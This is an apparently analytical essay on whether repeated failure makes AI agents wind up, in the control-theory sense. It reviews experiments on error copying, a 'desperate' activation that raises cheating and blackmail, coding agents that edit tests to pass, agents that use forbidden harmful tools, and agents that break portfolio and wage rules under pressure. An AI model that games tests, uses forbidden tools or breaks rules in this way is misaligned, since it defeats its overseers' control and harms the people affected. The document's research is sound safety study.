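The second condition separates windup from ordinary integral action. Pan cites a July 2025 bug report of a case that appears to meet it. One user's session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 1.67 billion tokens in five hours, and the loop continued through 253 "usage limit" errors, though repeating a request cannot lift a usage limit. The case doesn't show whether the loop pushed harder as the errors mounted, so it's unclear whether it meets the third condition.

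Pan also cites a benchmark in which 466 of 513 retries called tools that did not exist. Those retries were just as futile, but they failed because the agent chose the wrong action, not because anything outside it was blocked. A call to a real tool might have worked, so the second condition is not met.

Testing the third condition requires holding the present situation fixed and varying only the record. Otherwise, a harder task could produce both a longer record and a more drastic action.

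The fourth condition concerns what happens after the obstacle is gone. Testing it in an agent requires an obstacle that disappears at a known time, some way for the agent to notice, and outages of different lengths. If the excess is the same after two failures as after twenty, a stale belief or a habit explains it better than accumulation does.

These conditions also distinguish windup from two similar effects. A model that copies an old mistake from its context need not meet the second or fourth condition. A model that takes more drastic steps with each failure meets the first and third, but it has not wound up if it returns to milder steps as soon as the obstacle is gone.

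### Where an agent differs from a controller

An integral is a sum of signed numbers, but the text in an agent loop doesn't add up that way. According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), a critical difference from continuous control is that an agent's feedback arrives as a structured sequence of tokens, such as a compiler error, rather than as a real-valued measurement. Twelve copies of an error message need not have twelve times the effect of one, and a single message with a new detail may matter more than all twelve.

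In the tank, the errors over the whole episode had to add up to zero, and this determined how long the overshoot lasted. In a transcript, a success doesn't cancel earlier failures, because the twelve error messages stay where they were. Their influence might end at once, fade as newer text follows, or last until the harness trims the transcript. The tank's formulas can't predict which, so even if a transcript does wind up, we would need experiments to find its recovery time.

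A model can also reason about its history. An integrator keeps only a total, which can come from a short large error or a long small one, while a transcript keeps the order and wording of events. A model that sees twelve identical connection errors may conclude that the server is down and wait, in which case more failures make it act less aggressively. But as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* stresses, the model sees only the part of the state that the harness exposes. If the harness replaces the log with a message that attempt twelve has failed and the agent must try harder, the model no longer has the evidence that would justify waiting.

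Finally, an agent can take many kinds of action, unlike a valve, which only opens or closes. After a failed upload, it can retry, compress the file, look for another server, ask the user, delete something to make room, or stop. An agent can go "further in the same direction" only on a scale chosen in advance, such as attempts per minute or whether the action can be undone. If the scale is attempts per minute, a switch from retrying to asking for help shows up only as a drop in attempts.

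Chang and Geng acknowledge that PID control is only an approximation here. They describe the language model as stochastic and high-dimensional, and say that agents are not linear time-invariant systems. Stability proofs for ordinary controllers therefore don't carry over directly. A test also needs many runs, because the same record can lead to different actions.

These objections apply to the transcript and to memory, but hardly to the worker level, because that level is a signed sum and success subtracts from it. The harness that reads it also does no reasoning and can adjust only one thing.

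### Who has made the comparison?

Engineers have applied the concept of windup to software controllers outside industrial plants for years. *A Control-Theoretic Approach to Adaptive Video Streaming in Dense Wireless Networks* (2015) discusses windup in a streaming controller and keeps the error integral within hard limits. The paper calls this method conditional integration, but it amounts to clamping. In reinforcement learning, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses back-calculation in a numerical controller.

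*Anti-Windup, Hysteresis, and Oscillation in Distributed Control Loops*, an undated engineering guide, gives the clearest account of windup in distributed systems. It explains that controllers in computing infrastructure are prone to windup because they saturate all the time. For example, an autoscaler may already be running the maximum number of server copies, or a load shedder may already be rejecting all the traffic it can. The guide does not mention AI agents, but the worker example is essentially its autoscaler with agents in place of servers.

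Control theory has become a common way to describe agents. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) lists six such accounts from 2026, including its own. Depending on the account, the thing being controlled is the choice of tool or action, the routing between agents, the harness code, or the contents of the context. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) compares a model's output in tokens to a quantized signal, and irregular calls to the model to event-triggered sampling. *The CASE Framework* (2026) names anti-windup among the practical devices of classical control, but the ideas it transfers to agents concern feedback from guardrails and conflicts between control loops.

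Mistele maps the setpoint, sensor, error, controller and actuator onto a coding loop but includes no integral term. He does report a related problem, in which finished work accumulated rather than a record of failure. While his team was travelling or busy with customers, its scheduled loop kept proposing code changes that nobody was free to review, and the proposals piled up, duplicated one another and conflicted.

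Nobody seems to have published work that applies windup to an agent's failure record, so the evidence on whether transcripts and memories meet the four conditions has to come mostly from experiments designed for other purposes.

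## Does a record of past failures make the next attempt worse?

A record of past failures often makes the next attempt worse, mainly because models tend to repeat the kind of mistake they can see in their context. The effect is large in small models and some mid-sized reasoning models, and much smaller in the strongest models tested. An accurate account of what went wrong can improve the next attempt.

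### A running sum with planted errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps 100 five-letter words to integers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and replies with the total so far. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

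Long runs would often fail even if the error rate stayed constant. A model that gets each turn right 99% of the time has only an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score would have stayed level if the error rate were constant, but it fell as the runs went on.

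Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes are the cause, because the length has not changed. They found both effects and call the effect of the mistakes self-conditioning.

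Larger models handled long histories better. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. Their accuracy still dropped steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues read the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, which may be why the wrong ones did not lower accuracy.

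### Wrong drafts in the context

In a second study, reasoning models could not ignore the earlier attempts so easily. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is named for the tendency of failed attempts in the context to pull new ones towards similar errors. The researchers tested 11 models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics, two sets of exam questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the number puzzle Game of 24. They ran the proprietary models only on the mathematics. Each prompt contained a problem and one or two wrong draft solutions, with instructions to check each draft, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

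The drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task without help. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems for which these models had produced at least two right and two wrong solutions. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and 569 of the 2,629 questions in MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test. The drops are therefore larger than they would be on the full benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, lost 25 points on the MMLU-Redux subset, which would be about 5.5 points on the full test if its score on the other questions stayed the same. But the hard subset is more relevant to retries, since an agent retries only after it has failed.

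One wrong draft typically lowered the open-weight models' accuracy on the mathematics by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the effect varied widely across models. On the AIME 2024 subset, with 16 attempts at each of ten problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 83 correct attempts (51.9%) to 28 (17.5%), while GPT-5 went from 142 (88.8%) to 141 (88.1%).

GPT-5 lost about 6 points on each of two other mathematics sets and gained 1 on the last. Averaged over all four sets, it lost 3 points and GPT-OSS-20B lost 33. Gemini 3 Pro lost about 2, but six of its twelve published scores match those of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the second decimal, which may be due to a copying error in the table.

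Cheng and colleagues report the following percentages of correct answers. All the drafts are wrong, and a dash means no reported result.

| Task | Model | No draft | One draft, told to check it | One draft, not told to check it | One draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 subset | GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | – | – |
| AIME 2024 subset | GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
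| AIME 2024 subset | GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2024 subset | Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 76.9 |
| AIME 2024 subset | Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 48.8 |
| Game of 24 subset | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Game of 24 subset | GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.8 | 74.4 |
| Game of 24 subset | Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.0 | 74.1 |
| Game of 24 subset | Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 41.6 | 60.5 |

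The instruction to check the draft accounts for much of GPT-OSS-20B's fall. Without it, the model scored 41.3% on the AIME subset, a loss of 11 points instead of 34, and its average loss on the four mathematics sets shrank from 33 points to 11. The instruction made almost no difference on Game of 24. In an ordinary agent loop, the failed attempt stays in the transcript but the model is not required to judge it, so the smaller loss is probably the better guide for mathematics.

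Extra text alone does not explain the losses, because correct drafts generally raised accuracy. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) provides a similar control for a newer model, GPT-5.5. Adding task-irrelevant context changed its average accuracy by at most half a point at each of four reasoning settings, although individual answers flipped.

It is less clear whether more failures do more harm. When Cheng and colleagues put up to four wrong drafts in the context, accuracy generally fell further as the number of drafts grew. But going from one wrong draft to two lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score on four tasks and raised it on the four mathematics sets, while GPT-5's score rose on two sets and fell on two.

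Cheng and colleagues also ran the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, and Qwen3-32B still lost 24 points on the AIME subset, which seems to conflict with the running-sum results. In the running-sum task, a wrong answer is a single number, and the model can recompute the total from the dictionary and the list of words. In the drag experiments, the wrong attempt is a whole worked solution, and the prompt directs the model's attention to it. Thinking seems to protect a model much less when it first has to read through a plausible mistake than when it can work the problem out afresh.

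### How similar are the new errors to the old ones?

Copying can be measured directly in Game of 24, where the player combines four whole numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to get 24, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other.

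With the numbers 2, 2, 4 and 6, a wrong draft might be (6 + 2) × (4 + 2), which equals 48. Changing one plus sign to a minus gives (6 − 2) × (4 + 2) = 24, a correct solution at distance 1. Another solution, 6 × 4 × 2 ÷ 2, is further away.

For each problem, Cheng and colleagues measured the distance between the wrong draft and the solutions the model wrote with and without the draft in view. In every model, solutions written with the draft in view were closer to it on average, even after the researchers removed the sentence in the prompt that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. As the example shows, a close solution can still be correct, so closeness alone doesn't show that the draft did harm. Together with the falling scores, though, it suggests that the models carried over parts of the faulty reasoning.

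### Does it help to know that the draft is wrong?

A model might repeat a mistake because it doesn't recognise the mistake. To test this, Cheng and colleagues labelled the draft as incorrect several times in the prompt and warned the models not to copy its answer. As the table shows, the label recovered most of the loss for GPT-OSS-20B on Game of 24 but none of it on the AIME subset, where GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the label than without it.

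On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models in this test did better with a draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. The questions are multiple-choice, so ruling out one answer leaves fewer to choose from. Ruling out an answer to an open-ended mathematics problem doesn't help the model in this way.

They also looked only at runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nemotron-7B then scored 83.1% on the AIME 2025 subset, compared with 67.8% without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B still fell from 51.9% to 28.5% on the AIME 2024 subset. This selection favours runs that were already going well, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's drop more striking.

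The effect can build up over repeated attempts. In a test of iterative refinement, GPT-OSS-20B attempted a problem, then repeatedly tried it again with its own latest solution as a draft. Accuracy declined gradually from round to round. With majority voting, where the same model attempted the problem several times without seeing its earlier solutions and the most common answer was chosen, accuracy improved steadily as the number of attempts grew.

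### Agents with tools

A failed tool call in the transcript can make very small models more likely to write that same call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office where they looked up contacts, edited files and managed calendars. He constructed a faulty call for each test item and measured how likely the model was to write it before and after the transcript recorded the call and its error message. The faulty call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models chose the most likely token at each step, they reproduced the faulty call exactly on 19% of items, up from none.

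Gumaan then replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. Most of the increase remained, and he attributes 83% of the increase to the wording of the call being in the context. The message had only a small effect, which went in opposite directions on tool calls and program repair. Larger models within a family copied less. A trend line through all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan argues against relying on it.

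*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an attempt as T tool calls, each of which fails with probability ε₀ in a clean context and ε₁ in a context contaminated by a failed attempt. The whole attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^T, where ε is whichever of the two rates applies. According to Gumaan, a fit to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, puts ε₁ at 7.1 times ε₀. At that ratio, if a clean call fails 2% of the time, a ten-call attempt would succeed 82% of the time at first and 22% of the time after a failure.

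Benchmark results of this kind also reflect task difficulty. Suppose that on every attempt, regardless of past failures, an agent has a 0.9 probability of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 0.1 probability in the other half. Its first attempts succeed 50% of the time, but second attempts after a failure succeed only 18% of the time, because most of the remaining tasks are hard. In a fit that ignored difficulty, this drop would appear as contamination. The model also does not accumulate contamination, so ten failures in a row leave the context no more contaminated than one.

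Records of failed agent runs have a similar limitation. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, in which agents repeat earlier mistakes or build on their own wrong conclusions. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective, and nobody reran these agents with the mistakes removed.

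### How much of the effect is left in current models?

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) presents conversations, including some with GPT-5.2, in which errors from earlier answers carry over into later ones. These examples show that the effect still occurs in newer models, including a frontier model, but they don't measure how often.

Other results suggest the opposite. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in agent runs where the agent had recovered from the first. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, 76.0% when both errors were of the same type, and 47.5% when they were of different types. This fits the idea that agents learn from mistakes they have fixed, although some types of error may be easier to recover from. These transcripts also contain a successful repair, so the result may not apply to transcripts that contain only failures.

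Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test on current agents in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped 319 agent runs after the agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong restaurant in a weekly plan, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that ended up correct. A note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

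In another version, Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the transcript so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The share fell to 44%, from 50% with the original transcript. If these models merely copied what they saw, the share should have risen, because the rewritten transcript showed only the right value. But the transcript also implied that the entry needed no repair. The two edits differ in several other ways, including who appears to have supplied the value, so the researchers leave the explanation open.

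An accurate record of failure helped the two models in a second experiment, which used simulated everyday apps and varied the message that followed a change to a database. When the change had not taken effect, the models completed 45% of tasks after a truthful failure message and 28% after a false success message.

None of this measures how much drag remains in tool-using agents. Measuring it would require comparing an agent that can see its failed attempts with one that cannot, in the same situation and with the same information about what has happened. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the newest models. The best available figure for mathematics is GPT-5's average loss of 3 points. On the running sum, the Qwen3 thinking models lost essentially nothing.

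### Copying an error or overcorrecting it

The tank's controller acts to counter the error it has stored. In self-conditioning and contextual drag, a wrong answer instead makes similar wrong answers more likely, which engineers call positive feedback.

Suppose an agent gives a job a time limit of 5 seconds when it needs 30. An agent that copies its error tries 5 seconds again, or perhaps 6. One that overcorrects keeps raising the limit after each failure and ends up at 600. The Game of 24 experiment could have revealed overcorrection too, but the model's solutions were closer to the draft when it had seen the draft than when it hadn't, whereas overcorrection would have made them further from it.

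Positive feedback can raise the error rate without making it grow indefinitely. As a constructed example, suppose the chance of an error in the next turn is 0.02 plus b times the share of past turns that contained errors. With b = 0.5, the error rate settles at 0.02/(1 − 0.5), or 4%, and with b = 0.9 it settles at 20%. With b = 1, it climbs toward 100%.

These experiments support the first of the four conditions for windup, that the store grows with failure. A transcript accumulates wrong attempts, and more of them often do more harm. In the running-sum and wrong-draft experiments, a correct answer would have succeeded at any time, so there was no saturation and no obstacle that could be removed to check for overshoot.

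Copying and windup cause trouble in opposite circumstances. An agent that copies a faulty command will keep failing until something changes the command. If the command was right but the server was down, the agent should repeat it once the server is back. Windup is a problem in this case because the agent may have moved on to something more drastic by then.

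## Do repeated failure and more urgent reprompts lead to more extreme actions?

An agent that cannot upload a file might delete other files to make room, or falsely report that the upload succeeded. In experiments, some models break rules more often after repeated failure, while others keep following them. There is much less evidence that each further failure makes rule-breaking more likely, as the windup model requires, because most experiments compare pressure with no pressure and don't vary the number of failures.

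Failures and urgent wording are also separate causes. An agent can learn about the server from repeated connection errors, but it learns only what someone wants from a reprompt that calls the upload critical. A harness designer can choose the wording of a reprompt but can't stop a server from failing. Few experiments vary either the failures or the wording while holding the other fixed, which is necessary to find out which one changes an agent's behaviour.

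### A "desperate" signal that rises with each failure

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They then ran the stories through the model, averaged its activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result is an emotion vector, a direction in the model's activity associated with that emotion. They could measure how strongly the activity pointed in that direction at any word. They could also steer the model, which means adding the vector to its activity, and see how its behaviour changed.

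Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a test using coding tasks that the model could not solve legitimately. In one run, the model had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was low during its first attempt, which was correct but too slow, and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because the test inputs shared a mathematical property, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

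Steering showed that the vector affects behaviour. Across a set of similar tasks, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, and strengthening "calm" made it cheat less. Steering had the same effects on blackmail in a simulated office, where an early, unreleased version of the model used blackmail in 22% of runs without steering. Anthropic says the released model rarely does this. In some coding runs with "desperate" strengthened, the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical while the model cheated, so a harness that looked for agitated language would have missed these cases.

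The published trace comes from only one run, in which the signal rose with every failure, as a running sum would. But each failure also brought the model closer to discovering that no honest solution was fast enough, so the signal may have tracked that discovery rather than the number of failures. The steering experiments show that a stronger vector causes more cheating, but they don't show that repeated failures strengthen it enough to have that effect.

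Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the vectors are local, reflecting the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently processing or about to write. They found no sign of a lasting mood in the model's persistent activity. Earlier text can still influence the vectors because the model can attend to it. In one test, a user wrote that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the network's later layers, the "happy" vector still differed between the two versions during the identical part, and it differed strongly just before the model's reply.

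In an agent loop, then, any accumulated failure is probably stored in the transcript, not in a hidden emotional state that builds up alongside it.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), a critique from the same month, argues that the method cannot distinguish an emotion from a situation that usually goes with it. The "desperate" vector might instead represent something like having no good options left. This would matter little for windup, because a representation of a hopeless situation could also grow with each failure.

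### Cheating after a history of failure

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) compares failure and threat most directly. Ozer and Nti registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before running the agents. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In one task, the function had to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but a test expected 100 °C to give 210 °F instead of 212 °F. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the faulty test.

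Ozer and Nti tested five models on each task under three conditions: no pressure, a history of repeated and criticised failure, and a threat of shutdown. They ran every combination with and without a note that a human auditor would review all file changes, for 600 runs in total. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 combined runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%.

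The registered analysis grouped failure and threat together as pressure. Pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.07). The p-value was 0.046 before correction for the number of hypotheses tested and 0.093 after, so by the standard the researchers had set in advance, the study did not confirm that pressure increases cheating.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers then separated the two kinds of pressure in the three models that cheated. Out of 120 runs in each condition, the models cheated in 81 (68%) without pressure, 103 (86%) with repeated failure and 80 (67%) with the shutdown threat. The increase with repeated failure is large, but the researchers looked for it after seeing the registered result, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. Ozer and Nti suggest that the shutdown threat may have had no effect because models recognise it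 as a sign that they are being tested, whereas criticism for failure resembles ordinary work.

Even if the increase is real, it doesn't show that the response grows with the number of failures. There was only one version of repeated failure, and it always came with criticism. The failures were also part of the scenario, so the agent hadn't just made those attempts itself and couldn't examine them.

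A later addition to the study shows that the cheating depended heavily on ambiguous instructions. In 280 more runs, the researchers added a short passage saying that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test and that reporting the conflict is an acceptable outcome. None of the seven models tested cheated, with or without a history of failure. Without the passage, five of them had cheated in 88% of the matching runs. In these tasks, failure seems to have influenced how models resolved conflicting instructions, but it did not lead any model to break a rule whose priority was clear.

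### Experiments that combine failure and urgency

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is a safety benchmark that tests whether agents will use a dangerous tool if they have one, increasing the pressure in twelve steps. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model copying itself or acquiring resources). In each, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, and the instructions say that both would complete the task but forbid the harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the fault is in the system behind it, not in the agent's request.

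This comes close to the saturation described earlier, because calls to the safe tool have no effect, however many the agent makes. The agent gets up to 12 turns before the first pressure message and up to 12 more after each message. The messages become steadily more intense and come from increasingly senior sources, starting with automated notices and ending with senior executives. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses or threats to the agent itself. The whole history stays in the agent's context, and the run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out.

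At the highest pressure, the models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 79.0%. Without pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2.2% of scenarios and the small model Qwen3-8B in about 57.8%. These are older models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones would do the same.

Part of the rise in scores with pressure comes from how Sehwag and colleagues count. A scenario counts against the model if the model uses the harmful tool at any point in the run, so the score cannot fall as the run continues. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of using the tool at each of the 13 levels, however intense the message. Its score would be 5% before the first message and 1 − 0.95^13, or 49%, at the end. To show that the effect of pressure grows, one would need to know, at each level, what share of the agents that had not yet used the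 tool then did so.

The design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the failures. By the time an executive writes that the company is about to collapse, the agent may have seen dozens of errors from the safe tool. All six kinds of pressure raised the scores, though a deadline and an offer of more authority have little in common except that the safe tool never works in either case. The repeated failures may be the more important cause, and a version with twelve neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages could test this.

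In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) focus on pressure that comes from the task itself. They use the term "agentic pressure" for the tension that arises when an agent runs out of permitted options while the consequences of failure become more serious. Their preliminary travel-planning study used no urgent messages. They extended some runs beyond fifty steps without feedback and made the tools unreliable in others. Both changes reduced the share of constraints that the agents met. The agents may have been responding to accumulating failures, but they may also have lost track of their constraints in a long, messy transcript.

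The main experiment compared low and high pressure in travel planning, web browsing, tool use and a medical scenario. In the high-pressure tasks, the user's goal conflicted with a rule, such as a ban on flights when only a flight would arrive early enough. The score below is the average share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfied at each step. In the pressure isolation variant, the agent's planning component does not receive the tool failures or the urgent signals.

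| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | Change | Change with pressure isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | −0.224 | −0.125 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | −0.166 | −0.146 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | −0.130 | −0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | −0.104 | – |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | −0.034 | – |

Every model satisfied fewer constraints under high pressure. Jiang and Tang interpret this as trading safety for success, and GPT-4o did reach its goal more often, in 69.0% of tasks instead of 60.9%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest drop in safety, also succeeded less often, falling from 66.3% to 58.5%. The tasks also differed, and a rule that directly blocks the goal is harder to follow even without time pressure.

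The isolation results help separate these causes. If the drop came entirely from seeing failures and urgent messages, hiding them from the planner should remove it. GPT-4o's drop only fell from 0.166 to 0.146. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop shrank by almost half, mainly because its high-pressure score rose to 0.558. Qwen3-32B's drop shrank by almost two thirds, but mostly because its low-pressure score fell. Seeing the pressure therefore seems to matter a good deal for Gemini 2.5 Pro and much less for the other two models.

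The paper's evidence on urgency is a case study of an agent that had to reach Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. With urgent wording, the agent decided to book a flight as an exception after finding that even the fastest train would arrive five hours late. Without the urgent wording, it met the same obstacle and refused, explaining that no permitted route was available. This is the right comparison for testing urgency, but it would take many such pairs to show how often the wording makes the difference.

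### Does the wording matter by itself?

A reprompt may change a model's behaviour partly because it repeats a request. Ozer and Nti found this with a questionnaire in which seven models chose between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. From 27 such choices they estimated a discount rate k, which is higher for a more impatient chooser. In the usual formula, a sum A that arrives after D days is worth

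V = A/(1 + k·D)

today. The researchers compared the models' ordinary choices with those they made when told to think of themselves as being under pressure. In a fresh conversation, this wording made k 2.8 times as high. When it came as a follow-up, after the model had already answered the same questions, k rose to 12.6 times its first value.

At a discount rate of k = 0.002 per day, which is within the range of the models' ordinary answers, $30 in 60 days is worth $26.79 today. It is worth $22.46 if k is 2.8 times as high and $11.94 if k is 12.6 times as high. Ozer and Nti conclude that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. They did not try a neutral follow-up that only asked for the answers again, so it is unclear how much of the effect would remain without the mention of pressure. If most of it remained, even a polite reprompt could push an agent to abandon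 a correct approach.

By comparison, telling the models that they had failed several times and been criticised had little effect on their patience. It raised k by a factor of 1.4, or 1.1 after the researchers removed sets of answers that gave the same letter to every question.

The models also read descriptions of workplace dilemmas and said whether they would take a shortcut. Answering as themselves, they chose the shortcut once in 700 answers. Told to assume human impulses such as stress, they chose it 64 times in 700, and the odds rose by 40% with each level of pressure. The five levels, in order, were no pressure, a deadline, an impossible task, repeated failure and a threat of shutdown. Because these are different situations, the 40% doesn't measure the effect of one more failure. The models' answers also predicted their behavior poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 dilemmas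 but cheated in 103 of its 120 coding runs.

An explicit demand to break a rule can have less effect than a target that is hard to meet. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models in an economic simulation with 828 cases, in which agents managed portfolios, set wages or gave financial advice. Pressure to break a rule came from the user, from another character such as a manager, or only from the agent's own performance target. None of the three was consistently the strongest across the models. GLM-5 broke rules in 10.1% of its actions with only a target and 7.7% when the user asked it to, while the corresponding rates for OpenAI's o3-mini were 18.0% and 34.4%.

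The contrast was sharpest for limits on how much of a portfolio could go into one asset. No model exceeded the limit when a user asked it to outright, but two models did so in more than 90% of their actions when they had only a return target to meet. An openly improper request may be easier to recognise and refuse. Urgent reprompts are usually more like the return target, since they demand success without mentioning any rule.

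Other researchers have tested whether the tone of a prompt changes accuracy on exam questions. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o 50 questions in five tones. Accuracy ranged from 80.8% with very polite wording to 84.8% with very rude wording, a difference of two questions. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger test of GPT-4o, with 570 questions and ten runs for each tone. Polite prompts averaged 88.70% and rude ones 89.04%, a difference smaller than the spread among runs with the same tone.

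*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compares GPT, Gemini and Llama models. Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, though Gemini's accuracy hardly changed. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) also found mixed results, and rude prompts scored slightly higher in some cases. Tone seems to shift accuracy by a few points at most, in no consistent direction.

Rudeness differs from urgency, however, and a model answering an exam question cannot take drastic action. The coding experiment is better evidence on threats, and there the shutdown threat barely changed the rate of cheating.

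### A gradual increase or a sudden switch?

Ling and colleagues also ran their agents for 30 periods with a memory that carried over from one period to the next. The performance target rose every ten periods, except in a control group, where it stayed at its first level. In the portfolio and wage-setting tasks, the control group never broke the rules, although it ran just as long and kept its memory. Length alone therefore can't explain the rule-breaking in those two tasks. The PropensityBench scores don't let us rule out that explanation for that benchmark's tasks.

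In the portfolio task, all eight models kept to the rules for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate jumped to 87.5%. After the target rose again, the rate was 84.0% in the last ten periods. Seven models went straight from full compliance to breaking the limit in at least 90% of their actions. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed more gradually, with its violation rate rising from 0% to 20% and then 45%.

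In the wage-setting task, no model broke the rules until the last ten periods, when the target wage fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time.

These agents responded to whether the current target was reachable, much as a proportional term responds to the present error. If each missed target had made a violation more likely, the violation rate should have climbed within and between the later phases. But the experiment could have hidden such a climb. Most models' violation rates were already near 100% when the target first became unreachable, which left little room for an increase. An agent that broke the limit may also have met its target, so it had no new failure to accumulate.

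A gradual change in an agent's belief can cause a sudden change in its actions. Suppose an agent starts with a 10% belief that the permitted route is permanently closed, and an open route would fail half the time by chance. Each failure then doubles the odds that the route is closed. The belief is 18% after one failure, 47% after three, 78% after five and 99% after ten. If the agent takes a drastic step once its belief passes 90%, the first six failures have no visible effect and the seventh triggers the step.

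Such an agent would be drawing a reasonable conclusion from its record, even if it responded to that conclusion in the wrong way. Its belief also can't exceed 100%, while the accumulated error in an integrator without anti-windup has no limit. Ten more failures would raise the belief only from 99% to almost 100%, but each would add the same amount to the integrator's total.

An experiment could distinguish accumulation from a belief about the obstacle by giving agents records of three, ten or twenty failures in an otherwise identical situation, with the same neutral reprompt. Rule-breaking that levels off after ten failures would fit a belief about the obstacle, while a continued rise would fit accumulation. For this comparison to work, the rate at ten failures must be low enough that it could still rise. Repeating the test with an urgent reprompt would measure how much the wording adds to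 rule-breaking at each failure count.

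## Does the excess continue after the obstacle is gone?

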